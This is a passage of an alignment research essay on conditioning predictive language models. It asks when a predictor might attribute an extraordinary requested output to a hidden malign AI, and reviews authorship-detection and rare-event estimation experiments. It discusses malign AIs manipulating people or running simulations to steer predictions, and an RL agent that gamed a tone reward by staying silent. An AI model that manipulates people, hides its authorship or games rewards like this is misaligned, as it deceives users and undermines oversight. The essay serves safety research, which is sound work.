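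People in 2017 also can't work on things that didn't exist yet. Sumner began writing Bun in April 2021, so people had only about 19 months to port it before ChatGPT was released, and for most of that time it was young and unfinished. If the user adds the missing background to the prompt, the scene contradicts the predictor's training data about those years. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless think predicting altered pasts is very promising if a model can do it well. A user could then describe a history in which AI develops slowly and give the people in it decades to work.

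### Training only on older text

A predictor trained only on text from before 2022 would have very little AI writing in its training data. The data would also contain no record of the following years, so a user could describe those years differently from how they happened without contradicting anything in it.

The drawback is that the model wouldn't know about recent discoveries, current software or the latest alignment research, and the gap would grow every year. Hubinger and colleagues suggest limiting this problem by building datasets now that are large and varied enough to stay useful for training well into the future. They made this suggestion in January 2023, when the web contained much less AI text than it does today.

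Even without recent text, a model that identifies itself as a large language model can infer that somebody went on to build one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it might then take its own existence as given and predict only histories that lead to its creation. Those histories would contain a large language model, the kind of author the user was trying to avoid.

### Removing AI text from the training data

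Developers could instead keep recent text and filter out whatever an AI wrote. They would hope that the model learns about AI systems from what people write about them, but never predicts AI output because it has never seen any. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the model's "camera" would film only the human part of the world.

They warn that this fails if any AI text gets through, because the rule "never predict an AI" would no longer fit the training data. Some certainly will get through. If 24% of a billion web pages contained AI text, a filter that caught 95% of those pages would still miss twelve million.

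I think the filter would still help, because the odds depend on how common AI text is. Here the prior odds of AI text would drop from about 1 to 3 to about 1 to 63. But the odds would return to even for a request that an AI is 63 times as likely as a person to fulfil. The pages the filter misses would also be the ones that look most human, so the model could learn that AI systems write just like people.

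Developers lose much more data if they filter out AI-edited text as well as text that AI wrote outright. Removing everything with any AI help would eliminate about nine in ten of the biomedical papers from the end of 2025. Developers can't identify those papers from word frequencies, which only give a total for a large collection. If they remove only what AI wrote outright, the amount removed could still vary several times over depending on the detector, as with the ICLR reviews.

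A strict filter would also change whose work remains. For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of papers from South Korea had AI help, compared with 28% from the UK. A perfect filter would keep 72% of the British papers and only 15% of the South Korean ones. The model would learn less about what scientists in South Korea can do, and might underestimate how likely they are to have produced a given result.

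Another objection, which Hubinger and colleagues consider perhaps the most serious, is that a malign superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wants. The text would carry a human name and human wording, so no filter that looks for AI wording could catch it. The person might also have been capable of writing it unaided, so only the decision test would reveal the AI's influence. Training only on older text gives more protection, because it makes such an AI less plausible.

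## Why the predictor's estimate can differ from ours

To judge a request, a user must estimate how likely people are to fulfil it, perhaps from publication records or error rates. But only the predictor's own estimate determines which author it predicts. Suppose the user puts the chance of people fulfilling a request at 1 in 100, the predictor puts it at 1 in 100,000, and the predictor's hidden-AI baseline is 1 in 10,000. The user calculates odds of 1 to 100 for a malign author, but even if the user is right about people, the output depends on the predictor's odds of 10 to 1.

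*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model whose every training sequence comes from a different invented language, which the model is never shown. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, the model has to average the predictions of all the possible languages, weighting each language by how well it explains the symbols so far. Someone who knows for certain which language is right can improve the model's prediction only by giving it more symbols. Similarly, a user's confidence in human ability affects a prediction only through the text of the prompt.

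An estimate is stricter than another if it gives an AI author higher odds, and laxer if it gives lower odds.

### A nuclear war that the model considers too unlikely

One proposal for keeping powerful AI out of the predicted world was to condition on a nuclear war. Hubinger and colleagues consider such a war likely enough to condition on, but point out that a model with an advanced understanding of international politics might assign a major nuclear war an extremely low probability. A manipulative AI could then be a better explanation for the reports of war than an actual war.

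Suppose, using invented numbers, that the user gives the war a 1 in 50 chance and the research that follows it a 1 in 10 chance, or 1 in 500 for both. If the baseline chance of a malign author is 1 in 10,000, the odds that the author is malign are 1 to 20. If the model assigns the war a probability of only 1 in 50,000, those odds become 50 to 1. The model's estimate of the war may well be more accurate than the user's, but that doesn't help the user, who has still asked for something to which the model assigns a very low probability.

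For predictions of the future, Hubinger and colleagues suggest first eliciting the probabilities the model assigns to the relevant events. They expect this to be much harder for an altered present, such as one where the research appeared this morning. Asking the model in words is also not enough. If asked for the chance of nuclear war, it may give the figure a typical expert would write, which can differ from the probability it uses when it continues a report of a nuclear war.

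### Where the two estimates part

A predictor trained on much of the internet may have more information than the user about what people have achieved, which can make its estimate stricter or laxer. A user who has never heard of Barbara Cartland might think that writing 23 novels in a year requires a machine, but the predictor has her example in its training data. That data may also indicate that the mathematician named on a requested proof stopped publishing in 2019, which would make a new proof from them less plausible.

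The predictor's estimate may also reflect the person's character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A user who names an expert is usually thinking of ability. But if that expert has always been cautious in print, a triumphant announcement in their name is out of character, however able they are.

At the extremes of ability, neither the user nor the model has much data. In the earlier example of doubling a record, a model that learned a power law and one that learned an exponential tail could give similar estimates for nearly everyone in the training data, but estimates that differ by a factor of 500,000 for the requested output. The AI side of the comparison is even less certain, because nobody has a sample of documents by malign superintelligences.

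The model may also respond to cues that the user doesn't notice. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) treats words and structural patterns in a prompt as "keys", which are evidence about the prompt's hidden task. Similar patterns can be evidence about the author. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model's answers about whether it had written a text closely tracked a difference in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next word that readers can't see. If a user has a chatbot draft the grant announcements and abstracts for an imaginary research team, the drafts may look ordinary to the user but not to the model. Small differences per word compound over a long text, so hidden cues will often make the model stricter than the user about what a human could plausibly have written.

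Some cues are impossible to fake. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes. Anyone given the primes can check them by multiplying, but finding them is extremely hard. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to illustrate that some properties of the world are easier to check than to generate. They therefore doubt that a user can reliably pass off an invented observation as real.

The user and the model can also assume different dates, because a language model has to estimate when a text was collected. Hubinger and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present even when told to write from a future date. If the model did this in the earlier example of research that takes people years, a user who expected the five-year odds of 1 to 39 would get the overnight odds of 1 to 1. If the model assumes a later date than the user does, people have more time to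 do the research, but so does anyone building a dangerous AI.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest training the model on texts in order of date, so that it always predicts later texts from earlier ones. They are unsure how well this would carry over to distant years, because most training steps would cover short spans of time.

The venue the model assumes has a similar effect. If the user means one of the web's best-connected sites but the model assumes one of the least connected, its starting odds that the text is AI-written are nearly three times as high as they would be for the intended site.

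### A higher baseline, and a second one

The model's hidden-AI baseline may be higher than the user's, which always makes the model stricter. If the user assumes 1 in a million and the model's figure is 1 in 1,000, the odds the user calculates will always be too low by a factor of 1,000.

Hubinger and colleagues describe another baseline that a user could easily leave out, the probability that the model's training data come from a simulation. A future malign AI might run many simulations of the predictor to influence what it predicts. Anything the user conditions on could also happen in a simulation, so this probability also limits how unlikely a request can safely be. Dating the request to the past doesn't lower the probability of a simulation. Suppose an earlier date cuts the probability of a hidden AI from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, but the probability of a hostile simulation stays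 at 1 in 10,000. The combined probability falls only by about half.

Researchers disagree about how much weight a predictor would give this possibility. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) responds to a related argument by Paul Christiano, which he considers only possibly correct. The argument is that a good predictor must consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, having picked our world from the many they could exploit. Cohen and Hutter reply that the predictor could explain the same observations more simply by supposing that the data come directly from one of those worlds, so it should give that hypothesis far more weight. They add that if the explanation involving the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives.

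Their reply is a good reason to expect a small probability, but it doesn't include a figure. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model that considers only the physical process by which its data were really collected. They think we will probably need tools for examining a model's internals to be confident that we have one.

### What gets written down

A predictor estimates what will appear in its data, which can be very different from what people can do. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that engineers at some company have solved a problem, but companies publish such solutions only 1 time in 1,000. The chance of a human page with the solution is then 1 in 10,000. A malign AI trying to reach readers would always publish. If the baseline chance of such an AI is also 1 in 10,000, a published solution is equally likely to have come from the AI or from humans. A user who considers only ability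 would put the odds of the AI being the source at 1 to 1,000.

Publication can also make the model too optimistic about what people can achieve. Journals print successful proofs but rarely failed attempts, so a model that doesn't fully correct for this will overestimate the chance that a newly announced project succeeds.

The model may also treat a request as fiction. Hubinger and colleagues cite "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious prompt or an April Fools' joke on a forum. To exclude the joke, which would be harmless but useless, they suggest adding observations, such as the post staying up for several days, technical analysis by other people, and signed testimonials from researchers.

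Excluding fiction can raise the risk that the textbook comes from a malign AI. Suppose that out of 10,000 such textbooks, 9,998 are jokes, one is a real human achievement and one comes from a malign AI, so the risk is 0.01%. If the extra observations rule out every joke, and the AI can produce those observations as easily as real researchers can, the risk rises to 50%. The model assigns equal probability to the human and the AI in both cases, but before the jokes are excluded, the user would almost always get a joke.

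The model may recognise the request as a prompt. It might then continue with more of the prompt, which is useless, and Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to fix this for commercial reasons. It might instead continue with a chatbot's answer, since training data now contain many prompts followed by one. This makes the model more likely to predict an AI author, though usually an ordinary one. The user wants a model that recognises the text as a prompt but still predicts what would follow if the described events had happened.

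### A world where the field is further along

Not every surprise makes the model more likely to predict a malign author. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model asked for unusually good research dated today may instead infer that the whole field is more advanced.

Suppose people would produce the research 1 time in 100,000 in the field as we know it, and 1 time in 5 in a field that is ten years ahead. If the model gives such a head start a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of human authorship is

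$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{5} + \frac{999}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{4{,}800}$$

With a baseline of 1 in 10,000, the odds of a malign author fall from 10:1 to about 1:2. They would stay near 1:2 even if today's field had no chance of producing the research, because the head start accounts for nearly all of the probability of a human author. In this way, the inference limits how strange the explanation can be.

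The limit depends on the model's uncertainty about the real state of the field. If its training data include last month's papers, it might assign the head start a probability of only 1 in a million, and the odds return to almost 10 to 1. Developers could filter out the training data that make the request implausible, but Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model might learn to predict the filter. A more advanced field could also have more advanced AI. If a tenth of the worlds with a head start contained a malign AI that would write the research, the odds would rise again to about even.

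### What a Bayesian imitator cannot rule out

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that even a predictor of a trusted person has to leave some probability for things that the person would never do. They are concerned with reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers reward a model for good results. To prevent harmful shortcuts, developers often penalise the model for straying from an earlier version that only imitates people.

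The argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person acts and gives shorter ones more weight. Let $\nu$ be one of these hypotheses, and let $E$ be an event that has never happened. There is another hypothesis, $\nu'$, that agrees with $\nu$ until $E$ happens and afterwards predicts the single-minded pursuit of reward. If describing the change takes $\Delta$ extra bits, $\nu'$ starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of $\nu$. Because $E$ has never happened, both hypotheses have made identical predictions about all the data, so the data cannot change their relative weights:

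$$\frac{w(\nu' \mid \text{data})}{w(\nu \mid \text{data})} = \frac{w(\nu')}{w(\nu)} \ge 2^{-\Delta}$$

With 20 extra bits, the ratio is at least about 1 in a million, however many years of the person's behaviour the imitator has seen. As the data accumulates, more of the simple events have already happened, so describing a new one takes more bits. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

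When a request is for an unprecedented document, such as a full solution to the alignment problem, everything people have ever written is compatible with a person writing the first such document as people usually would, but also with something else taking over at that point. The user may be certain that a trusted researcher wouldn't sabotage the solution, but the predictor must still assign some probability to sabotage. That probability remains even when the request is well within human ability, so it sets a minimum risk for novel requests, separate from the risk that people would fail at the task.

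Further surprises can make the leftover probability matter. If it is 1 in a million and the next pages are ten million times as likely under $\nu'$ as under $\nu$, the odds become 10 to 1 against the human. But the imitator also assigns some probability to the researcher far surpassing their earlier work, which favours the human explanation. The theorem doesn't determine which of these effects is larger for a given request.

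Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, rewarding it when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral played the student and was also the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral.

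The closeness limit was strict. One version allowed a total of 10 nats over the conversation. A behaviour to which the imitator gives probability $p$ uses $\ln(1/p)$ nats, so 10 nats correspond to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, Mixtral gives this simple behaviour a higher probability than its frequency among real teachers. But they didn't count real conversations, and they acknowledge that Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator and that their theory describes an unrealistic algorithm.

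The agent found the silence because training searched for behaviour that earned reward. A single sample from an imitator would rarely show behaviour with a probability of 1 in 22,000. But a user who generates thousands of answers and keeps the most impressive one is also searching, and may select an answer that no person would have given.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the paper by Cohen and colleagues objected that a system able to extrapolate reward to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The reply was that reward may extrapolate further than normal behaviour. Someone might reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps that person would not take. An extraordinary request poses the same difficulty, because it specifies the result clearly but people's past behaviour is a poor guide to how they would achieve it.

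Cohen and Hutter, who also worked on the RL paper, think a pure imitator of humans is probably safe. They reject the argument that an imitator could come to treat its own text as the origin story of a superintelligence and act as that superintelligence. They ask why it would give this explanation more weight than the true one, that humans produced the data, and they point out that a human storyteller doesn't know how to take over the world. Their reasoning is convincing for ordinary prompts to a model trained on human text, but less reassuring when some of the training data comes from AI systems and the user has chosen a prompt that people would hardly ever fulfil.

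### Why the stricter estimate should set the margin

A mismatch is much more dangerous when the model's boundary is stricter than the user's. The model may then predict a malign author for a request the user considers safe, and the output may show no sign of this, because such an author would try to write like a person. If the model's boundary is laxer, it predicts a human author for a request the user considered doubtful. The answer may be disappointing, perhaps written by someone who only claims to have done the work, but the error doesn't make it more dangerous.

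A user who could read the model's estimate exactly would need no other. In practice, they have their own estimate and an imperfect measurement of the model's, and either could be closer to the one that governs the output. Take the figures from the start of this section, where the laxer estimate gives odds of 1 to 100 and the stricter one 10 to 1. These correspond to probabilities of 1/101 and 10/11. If the stricter estimate governs with probability $w$, the risk of a malign author is

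$$w \times \frac{10}{11} + (1-w) \times \frac{1}{101}$$

| Chance that the stricter estimate governs | Risk of a malign author |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 46% |

The stricter estimate largely determines the risk if it has any real chance of being right. Someone willing to accept a 2% risk would have to be about 99% sure that the laxer estimate is the right one. Averaging the two human probabilities, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, understates the risk. The average is about 1 in 200, which implies a risk of only 2%, but the risk is 46% if the two estimates are equally likely to be right.

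The remedy Cohen and colleagues propose for the problem they describe follows the same principle. It uses the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which deliberately underestimates the probability of every action. The imitator keeps a set of credible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models assign an action 10%, 4% and 0%, the imitator assigns it 0%. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take a given action.

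The drawback is that the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, so the imitator has to ask the person for help the rest of the time. It asks less often as it learns. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a modern language model, but a user can apply the same rule by hand to two or three estimates and not make the request if the lowest is too low.

Users also need a margin because of how they choose requests. Suppose someone considers 1,000 ambitious requests, and the model gives people a 1 in 10,000 chance of fulfilling each, which makes the odds of a malign author even. The user's estimates of that chance match the model's except for 1 in 50, which are 100 times too high. About 20 requests will then appear safe, with odds of a malign author of only 1 to 100, and the user will be wrong about all of them. A user who looks for the most ambitious request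 that still seems safe therefore tends to pick one where their estimate is higher than the model's.

The possible size of the margin depends on the baseline. At a baseline of 1 in 10,000, a user who accepts odds of 1 to 100 can request things that people would do at least 1 time in 100. If the user's odds might be too low by a factor of 10, that minimum rises to 1 time in 10. If they might be too low by a factor of 100, people would have to be certain to produce the output, which rules out any ambitious request. At a baseline of 1 in a million, the user can allow for the same factor of 100 and still request anything that people would do at least 1 time in 100.

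## What experiments show about how models and readers judge authorship

Users could leave a smaller margin for error if they could directly read the odds the predictor assigns to possible authors. Researchers have tried several ways to measure these odds, and their results depend heavily on the method.

### The article that named an AI writer

The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-002 generated the essay on the future of AI that ended with "This article was written by an AI writer." Hubinger and colleagues ran the model at zero temperature, so it always picked the most likely next token instead of drawing one at random. They could reproduce the essay on the same day, but the same prompt later gave different text, presumably because something about the model had changed.

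They thought the last line implied that by then the model was giving most of its probability to an AI author. A zero-temperature sample can't establish that. Suppose the model gives 10% to "an AI writer" and spreads the other 90% evenly over a thousand human names. Each name gets 0.09%, so the program prints "an AI writer" even though the model gives human authors nine times as much probability in total.

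The same problem affects the answer "Sophia", which the model gave when the question of authorship came at the top. Sophia is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot, so the answer is ambiguous. Even setting aside the model's later training, the example shows only that a model can name an AI as the author of a page, not how much probability it assigns to an AI author.

### Asking, completing and probing

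The simplest way to find a model's estimate is to ask it whether a human or an AI wrote a text. A method closer to ordinary prediction is to add the start of an author line, such as "This article was written by", and measure the probability of each continuation. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier, to recover some property of a text from the model's internal activity.

Hubinger and colleagues want every training document to carry its web address and date, which could also make the author-line method more reliable. If developers put these details in a tagged note at a random point in each document, anyone could add the opening tag to a new text and see what source the model predicts. An author field would work the same way if developers had trustworthy labels for it.

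*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the answers of six small open models with probes of their internal activations. Laubrock tested each model both as a base model, trained only to predict text, and after its developers had trained it as an assistant. The texts were German chat messages cut to 25 words, segments of local newspaper articles and textbook summaries, along with AI versions of each. He took each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the words for "AI" and "human".

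The table converts some of his results into the chance that a random AI text looks more AI-like than a random human text. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Chat messages | News | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, median across models | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B's answers, base model | 40% | 49% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B's answers, assistant | 28% | 52% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B's answers, base model | 32% | 40% | 65% |
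| Qwen3 8B's answers, assistant | 29% | 24% | 49% |

Several of the answers are worse than guessing, so the models must have been using the wrong cues. A general reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain the poor results, because it would affect human and AI texts equally. On the chat messages, most of the assistants treated long words, nouns and low readability as signs of AI writing, but the AI messages in this set used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' did.

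The yes-or-no answers were even less informative. OLMo 2's base model labeled 89% of the chat messages as AI-written when the two options in the question were in one order, and none when the order was reversed.

A classifier that used only word frequencies scored about 89% on the chat messages, slightly better than the typical probe. A successful probe may therefore show only that the words contain the information, not that the model uses it to estimate an author. Karvonen's chess experiment is better evidence of use, because changing the model's internal estimate of a player's skill also changed how well the model played.

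The signs of AI authorship also differ between kinds of text. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the news segments to the chat messages, the probes tended to rank the messages the wrong way round. So checking a model's estimates on news articles doesn't show that they will be right for proofs.

Laubrock also tested whether the models use prior odds correctly by telling them that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts. Raising the share from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so by Bayes' rule the odds that AI wrote each text should rise by the same factor. The base models adjusted too little and most of the assistants too much. Writing "experts wrote nearly all the papers in this archive" in a prompt may therefore shift the model's estimate by much more or much less than it should.

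These models are small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and nobody can rerun the authorship tests exactly because the texts are private.

### What the newest models can tell

Larger models also did badly on the chat messages. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages, but in a pilot test GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Opus at most 14%. Although Opus nearly always answered "human", its confidence ratings partly separated the two kinds of message, ranking an AI message above a human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt.

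*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with newer models and longer texts, which averaged 751 words. The researchers asked each model to list its evidence before deciding who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on prose was 55% for GPT-4o (2024), 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

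The newest models can also often tell which company's model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 20% of texts from the other eight companies' models. The strongest models attributed nearly every text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, and Desai and colleagues suspect that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output.

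Models rarely name the exact version of the AI that wrote a text, and tend to pick an older one from the same company. Fable 5.2 named the right version for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Since a model usually attributes an unfamiliar AI's work to a familiar one, it might attribute a malign AI's text to an ordinary chatbot.

Some evidence suggests that models recognise their own writing internally. Laubrock cites work by Ackerman and Panickssery, who found a direction in a model's internal state that tracks whether it wrote a text. Shifting the state along that direction changes which texts the model identifies as its own. This supports the worry that a predictor may detect its own output when a user feeds it back into the prompt, even if it would deny writing it.

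Desai and colleagues found that 9.5% of Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models. The model sometimes made the same argument about texts that an AI had written from a person's ideas, and in those cases it correctly identified who wrote the prose 35% of the time, compared with 80% normally. However, when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four verdicts changed on either question, no more than when they reran the same prompt. The model may often decide by style and cite the date afterwards. If so, setting a request in the past by putting "2018" on a page that reads like a chatbot's work will do little to make the model judge the author human.

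### How well models know particular people

A predictor can have detailed expectations about a named expert, as assumed in earlier sections, if the expert has written enough online. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, without web access or a list of candidates. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. One of the researchers, who had helped organize the conference, ran these tests himself so that the others never saw the reviews.

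Fable 5.2 infers personal details about writers as it works out their names. It correctly identified one reviewer for a Nature journal from the reviewer's description of themselves as a wellbeing researcher, their specialist view of how income relates to happiness, and their British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. Its stated confidence was only 27%. On the public texts it was generally underconfident, with an average confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%.

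Topic explains only part of a model's ability to identify who wrote a text. For 34 recent papers on language processing, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Familiarity with the writer matters even more. When Desai and colleagues asked the model to rate its familiarity with a writer, the rating predicted fairly well whether it could identify their work. It didn't correctly attribute any of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it.

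Models can also imitate people whose writing they can recognize. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum, and then asked it who had written them. It named the intended user for 74 (45%) of the 166 users whom it rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, but for only 14 of the other 399.

The test shows that a familiar style is weak evidence that a page is genuine, because the experts whose style a predictor has learned best are also the ones an AI can imitate best. Whether the imitations would pass as human remains untested, since the question assumed a human author.

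Imitations by older models were easy to detect. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet imitate two poets and two politicians. A classifier using only eight features reliably separated the imitations from the originals. The most useful feature was perplexity, a measure of how hard the words are for a language model to predict.

Gemini's imitations of Donald Trump's tweets seem more repetitive than the originals. In Alsadhan's data, 3,000 real tweets contain about 5,100 different words, while 3,000 imitations contain about 630. The imitations covered only economics and healthcare, which may account for some of the difference.

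### Readers and detectors

People seem to be worse than the best models at judging authorship. In *Can AI Replace Me Already?* (Hanania, 2026), the political writer Richard Hanania reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised him as the author of about 500 unpublished words on the *Iliad*, a subject he had never published on. He then wrote two short articles, had Claude and ChatGPT write their own versions from his outline, and asked his readers to identify the ones he had written.

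| | Article on a Senate primary | Article on housing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 613 | 592 |
| Chose Hanania's version | 67% | 47% |
| Chose Claude's version | 18% | 38% |
| Chose ChatGPT's version | 16% | 16% |

Guessing would give 33%, so both groups did better than chance. But of the readers who chose either Hanania's or Claude's article on housing, only 55% chose Hanania's. Regular readers did no better than others, but confident readers did. On the first article, 81% of those who had been most confident beforehand were right, compared with 48% of those with no confidence.

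Some readers misjudged authorship because they underestimated AI. One thought a joke about Bernie Sanders was "too politically incorrect and funny to be written by an AI", but Claude had written it. A predictor trained mostly on older text could likewise attribute an AI's work to a person, because that text describes less capable AI.

Laubrock cites two earlier studies that found similar problems. In a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues, people took first-person pronouns and personal experiences as signs of a human author, although these are unreliable. A 2025 study by Russell and colleagues suggests that only people who often use language models for their own writing can detect AI text reliably.

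Pangram, a commercial detector, classified all six of Hanania's texts correctly. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that makes Pangram, tested it on many more texts. It flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts as AI-generated, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of the same texts. Both caught about 97% of fully AI-generated texts.

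Newer texts may be harder to judge. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram considered human. Some of those articles may have been written with AI, since nobody knows for certain who wrote them.

The difference between these two false alarm rates matters most when AI texts are rare. Suppose 1 text in 1,000 comes from an AI and a detector catches 97% of AI texts. If it flags 0.01% of human texts, the odds that a flagged text came from an AI are nearly 10 to 1. If it flags 0.5%, the odds are about 1 to 5, so most flagged texts were written by humans.

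A low average false positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. If 100 of the 9,687 human writers had learned English late and the detector flagged 5 of them and nobody else, its overall rate would be 0.05%, but the rate for this group would be 5%. Second-language writers are an obvious concern because someone with a small vocabulary may write more predictably, and perplexity-based detectors flag predictable text.

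*Who Writes What* (2025) tests ten detectors separately for writers at different levels of English. The results also vary with the model that generated the text. In one comparison, the detector GLTR scored 0.98 on text from a large Qwen model and 0.60 on text from a much smaller one. A detector's average score is therefore a poor guide to how it will classify a particular writer's text.

Language models used as detectors could have the opposite bias, tending to clear second-language writers and to be more suspicious of people whose English is flawless. Given a story that a person had written from an AI's ideas, Fable 5.2 classified the prose as human because it contained ungrammatical phrases, such as "mistook greatness with size".

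### Does better work look more like an AI's?

None of these experiments tests the central claim about the human boundary, that a predictor becomes more likely to infer an AI author as a text's quality rises beyond what people usually achieve. Hubinger and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2023. They suggested showing a model an expert's and an amateur's attempt at the same task and recording how often it attributes each to an AI. They also asked whether these attributions match how good people and AI systems are at the task. No such test of base models seems to have been published since.

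The closest experiments are tests with human readers. In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), professional writers judged whether an expert, an amateur or an AI had written each story. Both amateurs and AI systems tend to use clichés, so a reader could mistake weak human writing for a machine's. Several of the writers said they could tell the difference by habits such as a strong topic sentence at the start of a paragraph and a summary at the end. They were identifying AI by its characteristic faults, and none of the stories was too good for a person to have written.

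According to Desai and colleagues, the newest models treat hedged claims and explicitly stated morals as signs of an AI, but precise factual and technical detail as a sign that a person had the ideas. These cues also don't support a simple link between quality and AI authorship. In ordinary texts, impressive detail may make a model more likely to infer a human author.

This doesn't refute the argument about the boundary, because human experts could have written any of these texts. The odds formula predicts a shift towards AI only for work that people produce much more rarely than AI systems do. The results do suggest that style can outweigh quality, so the model might classify a brilliant proof as human if it is written in a human mathematician's typical style, and a mediocre proof as AI-written if it has a chatbot's habits.

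A good test would have to separate the effect of difficulty from that of prose style. Researchers could take Lean proofs, which have little prose style, and sort them by difficulty, using how long each theorem had been open as the measure. They could then measure the probability that a base model assigns to an AI author in the author line. If the argument is right, this probability should rise with difficulty in a model trained on text from 2026, but hardly rise in one trained only on text from before 2020.

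Such a test would also provide evidence of how models judge human ability, which authorship tests don't measure directly. A model can recognise an AI's writing by its punctuation without being able to estimate what people can prove in a year. To find the human boundary, researchers would need to ask a model how often people succeed at tasks of known difficulty and compare its estimates with real success rates. The most useful tasks would be those that only a few people can do, since errors there most affect the odds the model assigns to a human author.

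### Probabilities too small to sample

The earlier examples used a hidden-AI baseline of 1 in 10,000. Checking a figure like this by sampling would take a long time. Even if none of 30,000 continuations came from a malign AI, a user could be only 95% confident that the probability was below 1 in 10,000. Someone would also have to judge correctly whether a malign AI wrote each continuation.

Reading the model's probabilities for the author line avoids the sampling, because the model gives every next token a probability, however small. But an AI author can go by many names, so the user has to add up the probabilities of "an AI", "Claude", "a language model" and so on. The word "malign" is also unlikely to appear there, since a manipulative AI would sign with a human name.

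Very small probabilities may also be inaccurate, because training does little to correct them. If something happens 1 time in a million and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, the error adds only about 0.0001 to the average training loss for that prediction. Giving 50% to something that happens 52% of the time adds more than eight times as much. A hundredfold error about rare authors could therefore remain after training, even though it would move the human boundary by the same factor.

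ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways to estimate how often a model does something very rare. One of them, importance sampling, draws from an altered distribution $q$ in which the event is common and then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[\text{event}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \times \mathbb{1}[\text{event}]\right]$$

Here $p$ is the original distribution, and the last term is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the event has a probability of 1 in a million under $p$ and 1 in 10 under $q$, and every example of it is 100,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$. In 1,000 samples from $q$, the event should happen about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of an event, so the estimate is 0.001 events in 1,000 samples, or 1 in a million.

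This works only if somebody can find examples of the event. ARC's alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need any. Its simplest version records how far a token's score falls below the top score on ordinary inputs, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and uses the curve to estimate how often the token should come first.

ARC tested importance sampling and extrapolation on random strings of tokens. The aim was to estimate how often the model ranked a particular next token first, for tokens that ranked first between 1 time in 100,000 and 1 time in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Extrapolation did worse but still beat ordinary sampling.

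ARC is still more interested in extrapolation, because some events are practically impossible to find by searching. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that makes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, produce a chosen output, but it's easy to estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function as random. A carefully hidden malign author might be more like this case.

Neither method is ready for that use. ARC's models had at most four layers, and the event was always a single token, whereas signs of a malign author might appear only over many pages. ARC suggests that a second model could judge whether a long output has some property, such as containing a bug. It could also judge authorship this way, but it would make errors, and even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would be as large as the baseline the user wanted to measure.

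### Whether an assistant is still a predictor

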